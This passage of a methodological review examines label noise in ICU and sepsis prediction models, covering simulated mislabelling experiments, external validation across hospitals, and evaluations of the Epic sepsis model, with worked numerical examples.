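Suppose half the patients in a dataset died, 40% of the deaths are missing, and Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, is wrongly recorded as a survivor. Among recorded survivors, 28.6% of the labels are wrong, so she is labelled as having died in about 29 of the 100 versions. If all 100 models predict that she will die, their predictions differ from her label in the other 71 versions, and her ambiguity is 0.71. A healthy survivor for whom every model predicts survival has an ambiguity of 0.29.

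The method changes the labels of high-risk and low-risk patients equally often, which isn't realistic. If Mrs Hale had a 90% risk of death, her survival label would have a 78% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.4% for a patient with a 1% risk. Many of the "plausible" datasets therefore mark large numbers of healthy people as dead and leave out very sick people who probably died.

Ambiguity also doesn't distinguish wrong labels from correct but surprising ones. In these experiments a recorded death is always correct, so its label never changes. But if a patient dies unexpectedly and all 100 models predict survival, the ambiguity is 1, the highest possible value. A researcher who deletes the most ambiguous patients will delete such deaths first. Nagaraj and colleagues prove that ambiguity ranks patients by their chance of a wrong label, but the proof doesn't cover this case because they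 treat the model's error rate as fixed.

Other methods also have difficulty telling wrong labels from correct ones that are hard to learn. Wei and colleagues note that either can produce a large loss. They recommend giving doubtful patients less weight, or revising their labels, before deleting them.

Even so, deletion worked well in the one clinical example that Nagaraj and colleagues present. They changed 40% of the positive labels in shock_mimic, then removed the most ambiguous 20% of the training patients, which was about the number with wrong labels. The final model's error on test patients was 14.9 percentage points lower than with the standard approach, which seems to mean using predicted probability to choose which patients to remove.

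They also used ambiguity to decide when a model should make no prediction. On shock_mimic with 20% of the positive labels changed, they withheld the most doubtful 40% of predictions. Among the rest, error was 6.6 points lower and regret was 5.9 points lower than when they used predicted probabilities to decide.

That result doesn't carry over directly to a hospital, because calculating a patient's ambiguity requires an observed outcome, which a new ICU patient doesn't have yet. The researchers describe a version that needs no outcome and counts how many of the 100 models disagree with the main model. They tested it on 992 genetics experiments, using it to withhold 20% of the predictions. The share of successful experiments was 10.7% higher than when they withheld predictions based on predicted probabilities. They don't report a similar result for hospital patients.

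Both clinical tests also used test patients from shock_mimic. If the researchers copied the deaths before they divided the data into training and test sets, nearly every death in the test set would have a copy in the training set. The models would then have been trained on these patients, and their errors would be lower than on new patients.

### Errors that depend on the patient

Tjandra and Wiens made a record's chance of a wrong label depend on its features. They used their two MIMIC-III tasks, which predict the start of vasopressor or ventilator treatment, and three non-hospital datasets. For each dataset, they gave every feature a random weight and summed the weighted features into a mislabelling score for each record. For a 30% noise rate, they reversed the labels of the 30% of records with the highest scores.

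They also gave one group more errors than the other. On the MIMIC-III tasks, they reversed 20% of the labels of white patients and 40% of those of other patients. This represents a hospital that diagnoses some groups less reliably.

These percentages greatly understate the noise, because only about 4% of patients in the shock task receive a vasopressor. Among 10,000 patients in the task, roughly 400 would be actual positives and 9,600 actual negatives. If the mislabelling score is unrelated to the outcome, the procedure relabels about 100 of the positives as negative and 2,500 of the negatives as positive. Only 300 of the 2,800 patients then labelled positive, or 11%, are actual positives. By comparison, chart reviewers in Rhee and colleagues' study confirmed 75% of sepsis codes, and the codes' errors were mainly missed cases.

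Tjandra and Wiens call their small set of patients with known true outcomes the alignment set. Their method uses it to train two neural networks:

1. Train both networks on the alignment set. The main network learns to predict the outcome. The second sees a patient's features and observed label, and learns to predict whether the label is correct.
2. Train the main network on all the patients, giving each one a weight equal to the second network's estimate that the label is correct.
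3. Hold the main network fixed and train the second network further, using both the alignment set and the main network's predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until performance stops improving.

In step 2, the method also divides each weight by the average for the patient's group. Otherwise, patients in a group with 60% correct labels would have an average weight of 0.6, while those in a group with 80% correct labels would have 0.8, and the model would learn less from the patients whose diagnoses were less reliable. The division makes the average weight 1 in both groups.

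Tjandra and Wiens offer a proof that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on the true outcomes. But the proof replaces each patient's chance of having a correct label with the group's average, so it doesn't cover the errors they added, which vary within a group.

For the MIMIC-III tasks, the alignment set was 2% of the training data, or about 310 patients in the shock task. A team of reviewers could read that many charts, but only about 12 of those patients would have received a vasopressor. The researchers also reserved half of the patients for choosing the model's settings, so the second network had to learn the pattern of errors from about 155 patients, each described by more than 18,000 features.

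On the respiratory failure task, the method scored 0.84, and the next best method scored 0.81. The standard deviation over ten repetitions was 0.01 for both. The score is the harmonic mean of the AUROC and a fairness measure, which is 1 if the model's rates of correct and false alarms are the same in both groups at every threshold.

A useless model can do fairly well on the combined score, even though a harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower of its two components. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and treats both groups equally, so it scores 0.67. The scores of 0.84 and 0.81 should be compared with that value rather than with 0.5. A model with a mediocre AUROC of 0.75 would also reach 0.84 if its fairness score were 0.95.

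The comparison was otherwise careful. Tjandra and Wiens gave every rival method the true labels of the alignment set, so their own method had no extra information. They also looked for conditions in which their method fails. On artificial data, it was the most reliable method until about 80% of the labels in the smaller group were wrong. On the real datasets, its advantage was clearest when the alignment set was under 5% of the training data. With a larger alignment set, a rival method that estimates how true outcomes turn into observed labels performed about as well.

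The method also tolerated an unrepresentative alignment set, as long as the smaller group made up between 20% and 80% of it. It did worse when nearly all the checked patients came from one group. A hospital that reviewed only the easiest charts to obtain could run into this problem.

### Errors that change over time

A model that predicts sepsis or shock every hour needs a label for every hour, and some hours may be harder to label than others. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) argues that methods for time series should allow for label error rates that change over time, and introduces TENOR, which learns from the data how they change. This avoids a weakness of the experiments with the corrected loss, which required the error rates to be known in advance.

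A single average miss rate isn't enough to correct the labels if the rate changes over time. Suppose the labels miss 40% of sepsis cases in the first hour, before test results arrive, and 10% a day later. A patient whose true risk is 50% at both times has a 30% chance of a positive label in the first hour and a 45% chance a day later. Correcting both figures for the average miss rate of 25% gives estimated risks of 40% and 60%, so the patient appears to be getting worse when only the quality of the labels has changed.

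Li, Luo and Aickelin (2025), in *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records*, tested a method on eICU, on emergency department records from MIMIC-IV, and on 13 general time-series datasets. It uses the tendency of neural networks to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Within each class, the method sorts patients by how poorly the model's prediction fits the label:

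- If the fit is good, it trusts the label, and adds copies of the patient's record with the timing slightly stretched or compressed.
- If the fit is intermediate, it blends the label with the model's own prediction. A label of 0 that has a 70% chance of being correct, combined with a prediction of 1, becomes 0.3.
- If the fit is poor, it ignores the label and learns only from the patient's measurements.

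The researchers didn't use a clean set of labels to decide when to stop training, because a hospital wouldn't normally have one. With 10% of labels changed at random, their method had an average weighted F1 score of 0.831 across the 15 datasets, compared with 0.829 for the best earlier method and 0.793 for an ordinary network. With 50% changed, the scores were 0.681, 0.644 and 0.482. The method therefore helps mainly at noise rates higher than most hospital labels are likely to have. Thirteen of the 15 datasets aren't hospital records.

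At some noise rates, three rival methods gave every eICU patient the same prediction and still got a weighted F1 score of 0.8595, higher than that of Li and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues rightly call this score inflated. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, so predicting the larger class for every patient scores 0.8595 if about 90% of patients belong to that class. The AUROC of such a model would be 0.5.

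### Methods from image recognition

Most research on label noise in medicine concerns images. In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024) tried three techniques from that field on blood tests and vital signs. The task was to diagnose Covid in emergency department patients at four British hospital groups.

| Technique | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
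| Label smoothing | Makes every label slightly less certain | A label of 1 becomes 0.9 and a label of 0 becomes 0.1 |
| Mix-up | Averages the features and labels of two patients | 70% of an infected patient and 30% of a healthy one gives a label of 0.7 |
| Neighbour consistency | Penalises different predictions for similar patients | Two patients with nearly the same blood results should have similar predicted risks |

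These techniques are easier to use than an alignment set because they don't require checked labels. Yang and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of positive labels and 0.5% of negative labels. They chose these uneven rates because Covid tests miss infections much more often than they wrongly flag healthy people. They report that the techniques substantially improved neural networks trained on noisy labels, and that combining techniques often worked better than using one alone.

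The techniques should help most when errors are scattered at random, because a wrongly labelled patient then has many similar patients with correct labels. They are less likely to help when similar patients have the same error. In MIMIC-III, for instance, MetaVision patients who died more than 90 days after discharge usually have no recorded date of death. A model that makes its predictions for these patients more consistent will reproduce the error.

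The original labels in this study already contained the kind of error that the researchers added. They cite a sensitivity of 80% to 90% for the Covid test, so the original labels were missing 10% to 20% of infections. If the test finds 85% of infections and the researchers then hide 20% of the positive results, the training labels contain 68% of infections. Evaluating a model on the original labels can't show whether it detects the infections that the Covid test missed.

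### Added errors and real ones

All of these experiments can show that a correction undoes the errors a researcher added, but they give no information about the errors already in the labels. Suppose a hospital's labels miss 20% of sepsis cases and contain no false positives. Among patients with a true risk of 50%, 40% have a positive label. A researcher who treats these labels as correct and relabels 20% of the positives as negative reduces the figure to 32%. Correcting for the added errors brings the model's prediction back to 40%, which matches the original labels but still underestimates the true risk.

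How much it matters that these experiments treat the original labels as correct depends on the outcome. Death in hospital is a reliable label, so treating it as correct in shock_mimic and shock_eicu introduces few mistakes. The start of a vasopressor is a much less certain sign of when shock began. In Tjandra and Wiens's experiment, a model that perfectly recovered the original labels would have learned when doctors started treatment, which varies with their habits.

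The added errors are also simpler than real ones. Nagaraj and colleagues add errors to a random selection of the patients who died, but a hospital is unlikely to miss 40% of the deaths on its own wards. Missing that many deaths after discharge is more plausible, but those omissions depend on where patients live, when they died and which software recorded their stay. Tjandra and Wiens make errors depend on the patient, but they choose the weights at random, so the errors have no particular connection with severity, testing or coding. Chang and Wiens simulate testing policies that hide the outcomes of patients whom doctors would not have tested, which is closer to what could happen in a hospital.

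Adding errors on purpose allows exact scoring because the researcher knows which labels changed. The researcher can also vary the amount of noise while keeping everything else the same. Chart review doesn't allow this, because it is expensive and reviewers make mistakes. A method that can't handle simple errors at a known rate is also unlikely to handle complicated ones, so these experiments are an inexpensive way to rule methods out.

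About a third of the 60 studies that Wei and colleagues reviewed used labels with errors added on purpose. They recommend testing on verified labels whenever possible and, if researchers do add errors, making the errors depend on the patient's features, which few studies do. They also advise keeping the share of positive labels the same, so that the effects of noise aren't confused with those of a change in prevalence. None of the experiments on MIMIC-III or SUPPORT described here kept that share the same. Nagaraj and colleagues' procedure lowers it from about 50% to 30%, and Tjandra and Wiens's raises it from 4% to about 28%.

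MIMIC-IV allows a more realistic experiment. Version 1.0 lacked about two thirds of the dates of death that version 2.0 gives for ICU patients. A researcher could train a model of one-year mortality on the dates in version 1.0 and test it on similar patients, using the dates in version 2.0. The errors in the training labels would come from a real gap in the records, and the researcher would know nearly all the patients they affected. Version 2.0 probably still misses some deaths outside Massachusetts.

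## Results in other hospitals and from models in use

A model usually scores lower at a new hospital than on the records it was trained on. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in the ICU. Only 84 included a test at a different hospital. In those tests, the AUROC was 0.037 lower on average than at the original hospital, and in about half of them it fell by more than 0.05. MIMIC or eICU supplied data for 70 of the 84 studies, and 36 used no other source, so a test at "another hospital" often means training on one of these databases and testing on the other.

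### Scores at home and away

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb to predict death in the ICU, acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and sepsis. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, did the same for sepsis alone, with MIMIC-III in place of MIMIC-IV. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports how sepsis models trained on MIMIC-IV performed on 40,132 stays in eight Berlin ICUs.

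In *APRICOT-Mamba*, Contreras, Silva and colleagues (2023) introduced APRICOT-M, a neural network that predicts a patient's condition over the next four hours. They trained it on records from a Florida hospital and 52 eICU hospitals, then tested it on the remaining eICU hospitals and MIMIC-IV.

| Study | Outcome | AUROC at home | AUROC away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Death in the ICU | 0.84–0.87 | 0.79–0.83 |
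| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Kidney injury within 6 hours | 0.82–0.87 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Sepsis within 6 hours | 0.75–0.82 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Moor and colleagues | Sepsis | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-IV to Berlin | Sepsis within 6 hours | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Contreras and colleagues | Death within 4 hours | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Contreras and colleagues | Becoming unstable within 4 hours | 0.84 | 0.82 |

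Rockenschaub and colleagues obtained their away scores by training models on three databases and testing them on the fourth. Models trained on a single database sometimes did much worse. The largest drop, about 0.2, was for kidney injury, when a model trained on the Amsterdam database was tested on eICU. Five training methods designed to help models work at new hospitals did not consistently beat ordinary training on the combined data.

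When a model moves to another hospital, its practical performance can fall more than its AUROC does. With the alarm set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, Moor and colleagues' model gave a median warning of 3.7 hours in the hospitals where it was trained and less than two hours elsewhere. At the same sensitivity, the model taken to Berlin raised an alarm about every two hours for patients who never developed sepsis, compared with every four hours in MIMIC-IV.

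### The prospective test of APRICOT-M

Contreras and colleagues also collected data in real time from 215 Florida patients between 2021 and 2023. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.98, but only 10 of the 368 ICU stays ended in death. The study excluded patients who died within 24 hours of joining it.

The model got worse over time at predicting which stable patients would become unstable. The AUROC was 0.84 in the training period, 0.78 for Florida patients from 2018 and 2019, and 0.72 in the prospective group. "Unstable" here means receiving a vasopressor, a ventilator, continuous dialysis or a massive blood transfusion, so a change in when doctors start treatment could lower the score even if patients deteriorated as before.

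The prospective AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether a patient would be unstable at all in the next four hours. This is a much easier task, because more than 90% of unstable patients are still unstable four hours later. The model's inputs include vasopressors and ventilator settings, so it can score well by recognising patients who are already on life support. The 0.72 is a better measure of whether it can warn staff of a change.

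### Why a score changes between hospitals

The new hospital may have different patients or treat them differently, or its label may have a different meaning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of patients matters. It tested a commercial sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis.

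A model that has learned from doctors' behaviour can predict less accurately at a hospital where care differs. If one hospital orders certain tests only when staff suspect an infection, the presence of those results predicts sepsis there, but it predicts much less at a hospital that runs the same tests on everyone. The models transferred to Berlin were vulnerable to this problem because their inputs included a marker for each missing measurement.

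The label's meaning changes when a database lacks some of the data its definition needs. HiRID has no culture results and eICU has few, so Moor and colleagues inferred infection in both from repeated doses of antibiotics. They compared this rule with the usual culture-based one in databases that allow both. Of the patients who met at least one rule, 69% met both in MIMIC-III. Only 42% did in the Amsterdam database, mainly because surgical patients often receive antibiotics to prevent infection. Without surgical patients, the Amsterdam figure rose to 78%.

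The Berlin data had no cultures either, and the researchers required at least three days of antibiotics instead. Only 74% of the MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis had antibiotics for that long. About a quarter of the patients labelled septic in the model's training data would therefore have been labelled negative in Berlin.

Training a second model at the new hospital helps to separate these causes. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that a sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, while a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV was thus the easier test by 0.075, which hid the eICU model's shortfall of 0.055 against the local model. The comparison can't show whether that shortfall came from differences in care or in the label, because the local model learns both.

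To isolate the label, researchers can keep the patients and predictions the same and change only the definition. Dutta and colleagues did this with three definitions:

| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |

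The AUROCs differ by up to 0.09, more than twice the average fall between hospitals. The model performed best on the Medicare definition, both by AUROC and by AUPRC relative to random guessing. Dutta and colleagues conclude that it did best on Sepsis-3, which has the highest AUPRC, but AUPRC depends on prevalence.

If changes in the label caused most of the falls in performance at other hospitals, performance should fall less for models that predict death than for models that predict sepsis, because death is defined the same way everywhere. Rockenschaub and colleagues' 2025 review found almost no difference between studies of death and studies of other outcomes. But the estimate is imprecise, and the timing and place of death still depend on how each hospital withdraws treatment and discharges dying patients. The result suggests that label differences aren't the whole explanation, but it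 doesn't rule out a sizeable effect for sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

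About 7% of those stays involved sepsis. At the alarm threshold the researchers used, the model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Out of 1,000 stays, it would flag about 190, find 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and miss 47. This agrees with a report by MedCity News (2021) that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of patients. (The same report says that it classified 63% of patients correctly, but an AUROC of 0.63 doesn't mean that.)

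Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team used clinical criteria based on the Medicare definition. Another hospital's evaluation that used billing codes found an AUROC of 0.83, close to Epic's own figures. The label is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because scores also vary widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 and attributes nearly all the variation between results to real differences rather than chance.

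### How the onset time creates apparent foresight

The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predicted risk could rise in response to their suspicion. Such a rise counts as an early prediction only if the researcher dates the start of sepsis after it.

Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, had a blood culture three hours before she arrived in the ICU and her first antibiotic an hour later. Suppose the antibiotic immediately triggers a model's alarm.

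| Onset set at | Hour | The alarm at hour −2 is |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture | −3 | 1 hour late |
| First antibiotic | −2 | No warning |
| Rise of two points in SOFA score | 6 | 8 hours early |
| Start of norepinephrine | 9 | 11 hours early |

The patient's doctors learn nothing new from the alarm, but a researcher who dates sepsis from the rise in her SOFA score will credit the model with eight hours of warning.

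The same effect can produce a very high AUROC. Suppose doctors take cultures from 100 of 1,000 patients and give them antibiotics, and 50 of those 100 later have the rise in SOFA score that completes the Sepsis-3 definition. A rule that flags every patient on antibiotics identifies all 50 cases and wrongly flags 50 of the other 950 patients. Its AUROC is 0.97, although its only input is the doctors' decision to give antibiotics.

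*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the first Epic sepsis model depended on signs that treatment had already begun. Dutta and colleagues report that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only predictions made before treatment counted. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* (2024), signs of treatment came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of cases. The AUROC fell furthest when the researchers excluded predictions made after a blood culture was ordered. Some of the drop may reflect how little data a chart contains that early, but a model that needs the later data can't help doctors decide whom to test.

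A survey supports the view that computed onset often comes too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that gives six hours' warning of that onset would alert them an hour after they would have started antibiotics.

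Researchers also have to choose where to end the records of patients who never develop sepsis. If they score these patients up to discharge, many of the predictions come from the hours when the patients are healthiest and easiest to tell apart from septic ones. The researchers who used the Berlin data tried ending each of these records at the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient instead. In MIMIC-IV, this lowered the AUROC by 0.14 for predictions made six hours before onset, but by only 0.06 when they counted every hourly prediction. They prefer to count every hour up to discharge because that is how a hospital would run the model.

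### Tests of the second Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in four health systems while it was in use. Over 227,091 visits, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version scored lower at every site. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

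These scores use the highest prediction from each visit. When Wong and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. The test left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The second version holds up better than the first when only early predictions count. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off for predictions to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.02, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The amount of warning is less certain, because one part of the paper gives a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset and another gives 1.5 to 9.1 hours.

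Dutta and colleagues found no drop in performance for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics. However, they had already set the Sepsis-3 onset at the culture or antibiotic, which weakens this evidence. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, although they report no significant loss in their discussion. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so this comparison probably covered a group with a higher share of sepsis cases and didn't test timing alone.

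Their results also differ by ward. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in the ICU, the setting MIMIC and eICU represent.

The three prospective tests differ in who saw the predictions and in what decided the outcome.

| Evaluation | Staff saw the predictions | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | Sepsis-3 | A rule run on cultures, antibiotics and SOFA scores |
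| Dutta and colleagues | No | Three sepsis definitions | Rules run on the chart |
| Contreras and colleagues | Apparently not | Life support or death | Doctors' treatment decisions, or the recorded death |

Neither sepsis study used physicians' chart review as its standard. Dutta and colleagues checked their code against 35 randomly chosen records, but if these came from all visits, only about one of the patients would have had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who received no antibiotics can't have a positive label. These tests therefore can't show whether the model finds cases that staff would have missed altogether, which is where an alert could help most.

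### When staff act on the alerts

An alert can change the label that researchers later use to judge it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but point out that sepsis was about as common before the new model as after it, and that the old model had already been sending alerts.

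A steady sepsis rate doesn't rule out the problem, because labels can move from one patient to another. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would meet the definition without any alerts, and a model flags 200 patients at random, including 10 of the 50. Its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the alerts lead staff to test and treat 20 more of the flagged patients, whose organs are failing for other reasons, and to overlook 20 infections among the unflagged patients. There are still 50 positive labels, but 30 of them now belong to flagged patients, and the AUROC rises to 0.71. The example is exaggerated, but comparing sepsis rates would also miss a smaller shift of the same kind.

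A useful alert can also lower a model's measured performance, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed for predictions of death. If Mrs Hale's doctors respond early enough to keep her SOFA score from rising, the alert counts as a false alarm even though it helped her.

Some researchers test sepsis models by whether fewer patients die, rather than by how accurately the models predict the sepsis label. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study by Boussina and colleagues in which hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced alerts for nurses. Dutta and colleagues cite another before-and-after study, of the Epic model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff may have begun to notice milder cases.

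Recording sepsis in more of the milder cases would lower the mortality of recorded sepsis even if every patient had the same outcome as before. If 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die, mortality is 20%. If staff also record sepsis in 25 milder patients, one of whom dies, mortality falls to 16.8%.

Hiding the predictions from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did, keeps alerts from affecting the labels but can't show whether the alerts would help. A trial could do both by showing alerts for randomly chosen patients and hiding them for the rest. Researchers could measure accuracy in the patients whose alerts are hidden, although staff who learn from the alerts they see may treat these patients differently too. To see whether the alerts help, researchers could compare deaths among all patients in each group, including those without a sepsis diagnosis, so that a change in who receives the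 diagnosis can't affect the result.
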